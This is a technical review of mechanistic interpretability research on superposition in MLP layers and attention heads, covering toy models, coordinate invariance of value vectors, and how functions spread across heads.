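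The clearest example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because the nearly 17 million direct connections between tokens (4,096 × 4,096) all depend on two matrices with only about 2.1 million entries in total. The direct path runs through the residual stream and bypasses the MLP, so the example does not depend on whether the transcoder has found the right features.

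Similarly, one transcoder feature in the MLP responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights raise the probability of tokens in Arabic script. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text raise the probability of parts of Chinese characters, which makes sense. The size of a weight therefore does not reliably show whether the model benefits from it.

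Turner and colleagues measured two other properties. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var*ₚ*(*a*)]

Here *a* lists the amount the weight adds to each possible next token's score, *p* is the model's probability for each token, and E is the average over positions in the text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large weight can be ineffective if it raises the score of a token that other paths always rule out, as happens with "utions". That weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

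Across the whole model, the vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from a final training loss of about 3.33, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

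This did not produce a simple description of the model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The most helpful 2.4% of weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, so part of the apparent complexity may come from the transcoder.

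### Can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

*Computation in superposition* means that an MLP layer calculates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which is different from storing features in overlapping directions. Being able to decode the functions' values from the layer is not enough to establish that it computes in superposition. Shi and colleagues note that, in some settings, a decoder can determine from a *random* MLP whether both inputs in any given pair are on, although the MLP was never trained to compute this.

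A toy network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 appeared to be a clear example of superposition, where functions share neurons. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. Without superposition, the best simple strategy is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is active, with a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the average squared error on its function is 1/6. The other 50 functions have no error, so the average over all 100 is half that, about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was using superposition.

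Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network maps its inputs to random directions in a larger space, and a residual connection carries them around the MLP to the output. Because random directions overlap slightly, each output receives small amounts of the other inputs. The MLP therefore has to learn ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* describes the unwanted mixing. Fitting part of *Mx* can lower the loss without computing any more ReLU functions.

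When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared. The loss of a network that had learned with mixing also returned to the simple strategy's level when they trained it further without mixing. Replacing *M* with random numbers restored the advantage, which grew with the size of the numbers up to a limit. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that *M* affected most. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reproduce the trained network with weights set by hand, but the tests leave little doubt that mixing caused the advantage.

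Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) replied in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the paper by Bhagat and colleagues, and the two papers' findings about the original network match. When trained without the residual connection on the usual squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained it on the fourth power of the error.

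The change matters because fourth powers penalise large errors more than squares do. Suppose a network can either get one output exactly right and another wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the loss is lower if the network ignores one function. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.82, so the loss is lower if it shares neurons between the two.

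The network trained with a fourth-power loss learned all 100 functions about equally well. Computing half the functions exactly did about 28 times worse on this loss. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to the same kind of solution.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how the network works. Each input activates a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so each function's result comes from the neurons in its code. When they copied one input's activation values onto the neurons of another input's code, the strongest output was always the one for the input whose neurons were used, not the one whose values were copied. Shared neurons leak some signal into the wrong outputs, and the network limits the leakage by making all its outputs slightly too small.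 Hand-designed codes with little overlap, together with three adjustable numbers, gave a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise describes the original network as mostly exploiting mixing and the modified one as computing in superposition. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition in a toy network, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models are trained on the probability assigned to the correct next token, rather than on squared or fourth-power errors, and these experiments do not show which solution that loss favours. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also cites perturbation experiments on large language models as evidence that these models correct errors in specific features. Theories of computation in superposition rely on such a mechanism, but its presence would not show how many functions a layer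 computes.

### When neurons and experts specialise

Training can also push neurons towards a single role. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on synthetic data. Each input belongs to one of 25 clusters, and the cluster sets which part of the input determines the answer. In the seventh cluster, for example, the answer depends only on the seventh of 25 candidate numbers. The network receives no cluster labels, so it has to infer both the cluster and the answer.

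They call a neuron specialised if its input weights point mostly towards the coordinates that matter for one cluster, within about 26 degrees. They then measured what share of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all clusters would get 4% from each. The results depended strongly on the nonlinear function:

| Nonlinear function | Active neurons, out of 4,096 | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | Over half of activity from one cluster, as a share of specialised neurons |
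|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU, a smooth version of ReLU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

ReGLU and SwiGLU use the two-projection design common in recent language models. Almost no neurons counted as specialised when weight directions were random. In a harder version, with 50 clusters whose centres overlapped in a 20-dimensional space, 22% to 75% of active neurons still specialised. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with small starting weights, that every neuron's weights align with one cluster early in training. The proof concerns the direction of the weights and does not guarantee that a neuron fires only for its cluster.

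These networks had far more neurons than clusters, so there was little pressure to share neurons between clusters. The clusters also resemble broad contexts, such as French or Go code, more than individual meanings. A neuron that fires only within one cluster could still mix finer distinctions inside it, and the scores would not reflect this.

Many current language models build in specialisation by using a *mixture of experts*, which replaces the single MLP in a block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared this design with a single dense network in toy autoencoders that reconstruct 100 features. Every network had 20 dimensions in total, which the mixtures divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts there were, the fewer features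 each dimension represented. Features in different experts cannot interfere with one another, because each expert has its own dimensions.

The dense network had the most superposition and the lowest error at every level of feature rarity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, not that each feature has its own neuron. They also say it is uncertain whether the results transfer to real models.

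In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the idea in 12 full language models with sparse probes for 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. A single neuron in an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. A mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion parameters per token also beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the number of active parameters does not explain the difference.

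The comparison favours experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer in a dense model, but from any expert in any layer in a mixture model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. A single neuron that identifies a concept well need not be monosemantic, as the compound-word neurons showed. The results establish that some concepts are easier to read from one expert neuron than from one dense neuron, but not that experts contain less superposition.

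### What the scaling-law result measured

Language models improve predictably as they grow, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is one reason. In a toy network with *m* dimensions and many more features, they adjusted a training setting to control how many features the network represented. When it represented only the most common features, the effect of adding dimensions depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell off. When it represented nearly all of them in overlapping directions, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m* across a wide range of frequency distributions.

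Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps between the rows of the output matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m* to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

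This is not direct evidence about superposition throughout language models, because Liu and colleagues did not measure MLP neurons or features inside the network, and their toy network leaves out the transformer layers. They nevertheless conclude that the models operate in "the strong superposition regime". If every token has a row of reasonable length, a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens must have overlapping directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the measured pattern does not show that training arranged the rows in any special way. The fit to the loss is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues did not vary superposition in the language models to see whether the loss changed.

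### Findings that are firm enough to carry over

Only some of these results are well enough supported to compare usefully with attention. The best supported is that neurons in the early MLP layers of full language models respond to many unrelated phrases, and that a few of these neurons together can identify one phrase. The natural counterpart in attention would be a head with several unrelated functions, or a function that researchers can recover only by combining heads.

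It is also well established that some neurons in the middle layers respond mainly to one broad context, and that silencing them mostly affects how the model handles text of that kind. There is little evidence on whether these neurons separate meanings within that context. In a one-layer model, there is good evidence that directions spread over many neurons can be easier to interpret than individual neurons and have the expected effects on the output. Interference weights are equally well documented at that scale, and they should also occur outside MLPs, since the clearest example arises in the residual stream, which attention layers also use.

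Researchers do not know how many features a trained MLP layer contains, what share of polysemantic neurons superposition explains, or how much computation happens in superposition. Without reliable figures for MLP layers, a difference between them and attention layers on any of these points would be hard to interpret.

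## What is the counterpart of a neuron in attention?

Sparse probing, activation scores and silencing experiments all examine an MLP layer neuron by neuron. An attention head also computes a list of numbers, usually 64 or 128, at each token position. The same methods could be applied to this list, but the numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Anyone with access to the weights can turn each number into a mixture of the others without changing what the model does, and the count of mixed units then changes.

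### What a head computes

Write *xᵢ* for the residual stream vector at position *i*. The query weights *W_Q* and key weights *W_K* set the score that position *i* gives to position *j*:

*sᵢⱼ* = (*W_Q* *xᵢ*)ᵀ(*W_K* *xⱼ*) = *xᵢ*ᵀ (*W_Q*ᵀ *W_K*) *xⱼ*

A function called the softmax turns the scores at position *i* into attention weights *Aᵢⱼ*, which are positive and add up to 1. The value weights *W_V* and output weights *W_O* then determine what the head adds to the stream:

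*hᵢ* = *W_O* Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* *W_V* *xⱼ* = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* (*W_O* *W_V*) *xⱼ*

The matrices affect the head's behavior only through two products, as Elhage and colleagues (2021) stress. *W_Q*ᵀ*W_K* is the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head attends, and *W_O* *W_V* is the *OV circuit*, which determines what it moves. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head has 128, each product is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 128. The OV circuit can therefore read from and write to at most 128 independent directions each.

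The head's only nonlinearity is the softmax, which acts on attention scores across token positions. If we record the attention weights and hold them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. The 128 numbers in a value vector *W_V* *xⱼ* never pass through a nonlinearity of their own.

### Why a value coordinate has no fixed meaning

For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *R*, where *d* is the head dimension, replacing *W_V* with *RW_V* and *W_O* with *W_O* *R*⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for every input. The OV circuit is still *W_O* *R*⁻¹*RW_V* = *W_O* *W_V*, and the attention weights don't depend on either matrix. *W_V* and *W_O* therefore can't be recovered individually from what the head does. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only their product can be recovered.

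Suppose an attention head has two value coordinates, where *a* measures how strongly a token is a name and *b* measures how strongly it is French. The value vector is (*a*, *b*). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*b* − *a*)/√2), so each coordinate now responds to both features. The new output matrix reverses the rotation, so the head writes the same vector to the residual stream as before for every input. A researcher would still find two dedicated units in the original version and two polysemantic units in the rotated one.

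The same rotation does change an MLP. With a ReLU on each of the two coordinates, an input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives (1, 0). After the rotation, the two numbers are about 0.71 and −0.71, the ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and reversing the rotation gives (0.5, 0.5). The signal for *a* is halved, and a false signal for *b* appears. In general, one can reorder ReLU neurons or rescale each by a positive factor, but not mix them. This is why MLP neurons form a privileged basis and value coordinates do not. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) likewise attributes the wider freedom in attention to the lack of an activation function acting on each coordinate.

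*GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) extends the argument to the MLPs of recent models, which multiply two projections. A rotation fails there because both the nonlinearity and the multiplication act on each coordinate separately. One can rotate the activations afterwards, but the rotation has to stay in the model as an extra step.

Bento and Seabra also rotated real models, looking for coordinates in which storing numbers with fewer bits loses less accuracy. They learned rotations for each value head and for the MLP activations in Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. At full precision, perplexity was 9.56 in the smaller model and 4.08 in the larger, the same as in versions with identical fine-tuning and no rotation. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the rotated versions had much lower perplexity than the unrotated ones, at 16.76 against 27.69 in the smaller model and 5.45 against 13.22 in the larger.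 Rounding acts on each number separately, so its effect depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Position encoding and shared heads

In the formula for *sᵢⱼ*, the coordinates of queries and keys can be changed as freely as those of values, but most current models modify that formula. *Rotary position encoding* groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes (*W_Q* *xᵢ*)ᵀ Θ (*W_K* *xⱼ*), where the matrix Θ depends on the distance between the two tokens. A change of coordinates now cancels only if it commutes with Θ at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leaves one rotation and one scaling per pair. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 adjustable numbers, compared with 16,384 in a general matrix.

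Rotary encoding therefore distinguishes each *pair* of query and key coordinates from the others, but not the single coordinates within a pair. Each pair rotates at its own speed. In the standard design, the fastest of 64 pairs turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. A fast pair can help a head pick out the previous token, while a slow one is almost unaffected by position. The head also has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. *W_V* and *W_O* can still be rewritten in any basis without changing the head's output, because no rotation is applied between them.

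In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of key and value weights but keep their own query and output weights. If *R* changes the shared value weights, the output weights of every head in the group have to undo the same *R*, so *R* can't be chosen separately for each head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that, without rotary encoding, the remaining freedom is one pair of invertible matrices per group. A layer with 32 heads in 8 groups therefore has 8 free value matrices instead of 32. Each of the 8 can still be any invertible matrix, so a shared value coordinate is as arbitrary as an unshared one.

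| Numbers | Changes that leave the model's function the same | Smallest unit with a fixed identity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron activations | Reordering, and rescaling each neuron by a positive factor | One neuron |
| Values | Any invertible matrix, one per value head | All of a value head's coordinates together |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix, one per key head | All of a key head's coordinates together |
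| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | One rotation and one scaling per pair | One pair |

Whole heads have a fixed identity. Each head has its own softmax, so information can't be rotated from one head into another as it can within a head. Tran and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about attention layers without rotary encoding. If two such layers give the same output for every input, their weight matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, then the layers have the same number of heads, and the heads match one to one, with equal QK and OV matrices. Almost all possible weights meet the conditions on rank and QK matrices.

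Neurons should therefore be compared with whole heads and their combined matrices. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) likens these combined matrices to the observables of a physical theory, which are often fewer than its parameters. A measure of mixing in attention should give the same result before and after the change from *W_V* to *RW_V*. The overlap between the OV circuit's outputs for two features meets this requirement, but the number of value coordinates that respond to both does not, because the change can alter it.

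A head can still write in 128 independent directions, whereas a neuron has only one output direction. The singular vectors of the head's combined OV matrix split it into up to 128 pairs of read and write directions, which don't depend on the value coordinates. But singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so they can't all line up with features that overlap, and the model may not use them as separate units.

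### Three things called mixing

Researchers use the language of mixing for three different situations in attention, which need different evidence.

*Features can overlap in the residual stream that a head reads.* MLP layers read the same stream, so this overlap is not specific to attention. The overlap inside the head can differ, because the head reads the stream only through its own weights. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Haiku 3.5 in *HeadVis*, a tool for viewing what heads do across a wide range of text. One head attends from a country to places outside it. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of +0.17. The average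 cosine between the head's query for the country and its keys is −0.47 for those cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere.

The negative sign does not depend on the head's coordinates, because any change of coordinates that preserves the scores also preserves the sign of each query–key product. The similarity between two *keys*, however, can depend on the coordinates. In another head, which helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, Luger and colleagues found that features almost at right angles in the stream lie close together after the key weights are applied. Rotating the key coordinates would preserve that closeness, but stretching them could change it.

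*One head can have several functions.* Luger and colleagues also examined a head that earlier research had linked to tracking the width of a line of text. They found that it attends from a line break to the previous one, from the second part of a split word to the first ("ability" to "interpret"), and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. These behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers looked at, but the description is incomplete. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not expected.

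A head with several functions is polysemantic, but that implies less than it would for a neuron. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can distinguish its triggers only by using other neurons too. Luger and colleagues regard this as superposition by definition, although Shi and colleagues' stricter definition would exclude two neurons that only mix two perpendicular features. A head can write the result of each function in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish the results using that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues do not know whether their three-function head works this way or also relies on other heads.

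Functions that share a head can still interfere. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a one-layer model that make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases, the head attends back to "keep". The OV circuit's only input is "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" together, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

One function can involve several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that attention layers consist of many "attention units", each of which moves one kind of information between certain tokens. In their hypothesis, a unit can extend over several heads and a head can contain several units, which they call *attention superposition*. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention*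 that language models spread functions over several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) find simple weight components in language models that typically span several heads.

A function can also need several heads because one head cannot compute it, even when heads are not scarce. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a known random process. For some settings of the process, the best belief update gives earlier tokens weights that alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head could not produce this pattern. A model with two heads learned it, using one for the positive part and the other for the negative part.

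### When is a head a computational unit?

An ICML 2026 study, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, examines these possibilities in transformers whose correct computation is known. It uses *factored* processes, in which several hidden processes run side by side and each token reflects all of them. An earlier paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), studied what models learn from such data. In one experiment, five independent processes jointly determined each token, which was one of 432 possibilities. Tracking every combination of their hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained model's activations occupied about 10 dimensions, with a perpendicular subspace of the residual stream for each process.

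In the ICML study, the processes are neatly separated in the stream but do not always have their own heads. Some heads specialise in one process, some combine with others to handle a single process, and some contribute to several at once. The pattern depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

Two attention heads can share two separate computations, with both heads contributing to each. For example, one process's update might weight earlier tokens by 0.7 to the power of their distance (1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on), while a second process needs the same sizes with alternating signs (1, −0.7, 0.49, −0.34). Head A can attend only to tokens at even distances and head B only to tokens at odd distances, each with weights in the ratio 1, 0.49, 0.24 and so on. Because each head's weights add up to 1, in a long text A gives distance 0 the same weight as B gives distance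 1, so B has to write at 0.7 times A's strength. A writes with a positive sign in both processes' subspaces, while B writes with a positive sign in the first and a negative sign in the second. Apart from an overall scale, A's attention pattern plus 0.7 times B's gives the first update, and A's pattern minus 0.7 times B's gives the second.

Neither head's attention pattern, taken alone, would look like either update. The study therefore introduces *effective subspace attention*, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace. In the construction, this kind of measure would scale B's pattern by 0.7, then add it to A's for one process and subtract it from A's for the other.

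The result shows that the same heads can process features that are at right angles in the residual stream, so measuring overlap in the stream cannot establish which heads process which features. However, the study used artificial models and data, and it does not establish how common shared circuits are in language models. In a language model, a head that nobody can interpret may have several functions, be one part of a larger circuit, or be the wrong unit to study.

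### What papers mean by "attention neurons"

Some papers nevertheless refer to *attention neurons*, usually meaning the output channels of a projection, which are the individual entries of the vectors that *W_Q*, *W_K*, *W_V* or *W_O* produces. The channels that Wang and colleagues silenced come just before *W_O*. They are weighted averages of value coordinates, so they are just as arbitrary. Other researchers avoid the term. The neuron-level analysis in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, covers only MLPs.

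The choice of coordinates affects what a silencing experiment can show. In the head with one coordinate for names and one for French, silencing the name coordinate on a token that is a name but not French removes the name signal completely and leaves the French signal unchanged. In the rotated version, silencing the first coordinate on the same token leaves the name signal at half strength and writes a false French signal of −½. The two versions are the same model, yet silencing would reveal a unit dedicated to names in the first and a mixed unit in the second.

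Effects can also look weak when a direction is spread over many channels. Silencing one channel removes a direction that matters for code if the direction lies along that channel, but removes less than 1% of its squared length if the direction extends evenly over 128 channels. Wang and colleagues' weak and unspecific results for attention may therefore be due as much to the choice of coordinates as to the model, so they are poor evidence that attention is less specialised than MLPs. Counts of how many channels two tasks share have the same weakness.

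Channels could still acquire some meaning in practice, because training depends on the choice of coordinates. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard training algorithm treats all equivalent versions of a transformer alike, so two models that start by computing the same function can develop differently. For example, the popular algorithm Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, also favours some versions over others. But rotations leave that penalty unchanged, as Bento and Seabra point out, so it does not rule out the 45-degree example.

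The rotation argument suggests a control for testing whether training lines up value channels with features. A researcher can measure how specialised single channels look, then rotate each value head at random, correct the output weights to compensate, and measure again. If single channels look no more specialised in the original model than in the rotated one, they have no special status. If they look clearly more specialised, training has favoured them even though the architecture does not.

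In a different approach, He and colleagues learn units that behave more like neurons. They train many small heads to replace an attention layer. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, so its activation is a single number, as a neuron's is. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 heads of a layer, with 128 active at each token. These units resemble neurons only in what they read and write. Reducing the number of dimensions that determine where a unit attends made the replacement markedly less accurate, so He and colleagues kept the original 128 dimensions and had groups of units share them.

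These units do not depend on the coordinates of the original heads, because training uses only the layer's inputs and outputs. The method does assume that each unit moves information along one direction. Luger and colleagues object that some functions, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word, naturally involve many directions, and that such a method splits them into many pieces. The number of learned units therefore depends partly on how many directions each unit is allowed to use, a choice that does not arise for MLP neurons.

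## Are operations spread across attention heads?

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if *A* appeared earlier and the current token is *B*, predict *C*". Two such rules, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", conflict because a single head confuses them. For *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common, and focused on rules that conflict in this way. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, each rule used at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

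### How two heads can follow many rules

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a model with only two heads can follow a large number of such rules without error. Applied to the "keep" rules, the method is as follows:

- Head A always attends to the current token. On "in" it raises the score of "mind", and on "at" it raises the score of "bay".
- Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head A's output.

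Head A's prediction remains if "keep" is present, but the two heads' outputs cancel if it is absent. Adding another rule that starts with "keep" doesn't require a third head. In trained models the arrangement is less tidy, and the two heads divide the rules between them.

Once the researchers understood the method, they were no longer certain that superposition was the right word for it. If each skip-trigram counts as an operation, the model performs many more operations than it has heads. But it can also be described as using two heads for just two operations, predicting from the current token and cancelling that prediction unless "keep" is present. *Gated Attention Blocks*, from a 2023 training programme, still treats this kind of reinforcement and cancellation between heads as a form of attention head superposition, and proposes an architecture that removes it in toy models.

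A later toy model, described in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, avoids the ambiguity by fixing the operations in advance. There were five operations, each with its own random OV matrix and, for every example, a new random attention pattern. Most entries of both were zero. The model had two heads and was trained to reproduce the sum of the five operations' outputs after that sum had passed through a ReLU. It learned a single 2×5 mixing matrix that combined the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

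A little algebra shows why this resembles superposition of features. Let *T*(*k*, *l*) be the output when information follows the attention pattern of operation *k* but passes through the OV matrix of operation *l*. The target is ReLU(Σₖ *T*(*k*, *k*)). Multiplying out the two heads gives

ReLU(Σₖ Σₗ *Gₖₗ* *T*(*k*, *l*))

where *G* is the Gram matrix of the mixing matrix's columns. Five operations therefore share two heads in the same way as five features share two dimensions. The off-diagonal entries of *G* are interference, in which one operation's attention pattern moves another operation's information.

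The smallest case has one head and two operations, with mixing weights of +1 and −1. If only the first operation's pattern is active, the output before the ReLU is *T*(1, 1) − *T*(1, 2). If both terms are positive and the two OV matrices write to different coordinates, the ReLU removes the unwanted term, *T*(1, 2), and the head performs only the first operation. If both patterns are active, more unwanted terms appear, and some may affect coordinates that matter.

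In the experiment, the columns of the mixing matrix formed an arrangement much like that in the toy networks for features. When the OV matrices had few zeros, the researchers mostly saw no sign of superposition. This makes sense if the unwanted terms then fall on the same coordinates as the wanted ones, where a ReLU cannot separate them.

The toy model shows that attention operations can be in superposition, but under easier conditions than those in a language model. Its heads receive finished attention patterns and can subtract one from another. A head in a language model has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and its attention weights cannot be negative.

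Attention superposition in the strict sense means that a layer carries out more separate operations than it has heads, and does so by spreading operations across heads. Either condition can occur without the other. A layer with 12 heads could use four heads for each of three operations, so that every operation is spread but there are fewer operations than heads. Or each of the 12 heads could perform ten operations by itself, giving 120 operations with none of them spread.

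### Why many small heads can hold more

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) considers the case where each head holds many operations by itself, and examines how large the query and key weights must be for a layer to store a given number of relations between tokens. In the simplest version, each of *m* items has one partner that it must attend to whenever the partner is in the text. The items' vectors have only *d* dimensions, with *d* smaller than *m*, so they overlap. The limited resource is the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the dimensions per head.

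In Adler's construction, every item has a random code of +1s and −1s as its key, and each item's query is its partner's code. With *dₖ* dimensions in a head, a matching pair scores about *dₖ*, while other pairs score close to zero. However, the head first has to work out which item it is reading from the overlapping vectors, and the result contains traces of other items. For a head that serves *B* items, the resulting noise is roughly

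(*B* / *d*) · √(*dₖ* log *m*)

The noise has to stay well below *dₖ*, so *dₖ* must grow in proportion to (*B*/*d*)² log *m*. The total *dₖ* across heads grows as (*m*/*d*)² log *m* if one head handles all *m* items, but only as (*m*/*d*) log *m* if *m*/*d* heads handle *d* items each. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, dividing the work among eight heads reduces this total about eightfold. The comparison is specific to this construction and does not rule out a more efficient design with one head.

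The advantage also depends on how the heads' scores combine. If the scores were added, several small heads would be equivalent to one large head. Adler's main model takes the highest score from any head, so noise in the other heads does not accumulate. A version with a softmax in each head keeps the advantage but needs a somewhat larger budget.

Trained networks behaved much as predicted. Across 12 combinations of *m* and *d*, the smallest budget that gave nearly perfect results was about 1.19 · *m* log *m* / *d*. Adler also trained a full transformer block on 6,144 tokens with fixed vectors from GPT-2. The block had to recall a memorised partner for a given token, then report which other token the text paired with that partner. Accuracy approached 100% with several heads and a total key dimension of 512. With one head and a key dimension of 256 or more, some training runs failed completely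 and the rest stalled at about 81%, although the task never required attention to more than one place.

The construction assigns each relation to exactly one head. A layer can therefore store many more relations than it has heads without spreading any relation across several heads, so the large number of relations in a language model is not evidence that they are spread this way. The experiments measured accuracy and did not determine how the relations were divided among the trained heads.

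*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that may spread an operation across its attention heads. Each training sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image to label. There are 12,800 classes of character, and the correct label is always one of the two in the sequence. By the end of training, the eight heads in the second layer attend to the third image's correct label, even when researchers have placed it after the wrong character. In effect, the model has memorised 12,800 skip-trigrams using eight heads with eight dimensions each.

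On average, each of the eight heads gives the correct label about 80% of its attention, but on individual sequences their attention can differ considerably. Singh and colleagues made one head at a time concentrate its attention more on its preferred label. This improved accuracy when the other heads were switched off but often reduced it when all heads were active, so the heads' contributions depend on one another.

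Singh and colleagues suspect superposition but call this somewhat speculative. Several heads doing the same job imperfectly could produce the same result. For example, if two heads each favour the correct label by 0.2 and a third favours the wrong one by 0.3, the correct label wins by 0.1. If sharpening raises the third head's margin to 0.9, the wrong label wins, even if sharpening makes that head more accurate over many sequences.

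### Tracing features back to heads

The first systematic evidence from language models came from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024). The researchers joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector, before the output weights act on it, and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct that vector. Each dictionary entry the autoencoder learns can therefore span several heads. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, they judged about 80% of a sample of active entries to be interpretable.

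Each entry's direction consists of one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues estimate how much head *k* contributes to entry *i* from the length of its slice:

*hᵢₖ* = ‖*dᵢₖ*‖ / Σⱼ ‖*dᵢⱼ*‖

If an entry has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and zero elsewhere, the heads' shares are 57% and 43%. These shares are approximate because they depend on the arbitrary scale of each head's value coordinates. Measuring what each slice writes to the residual stream would avoid this dependence.

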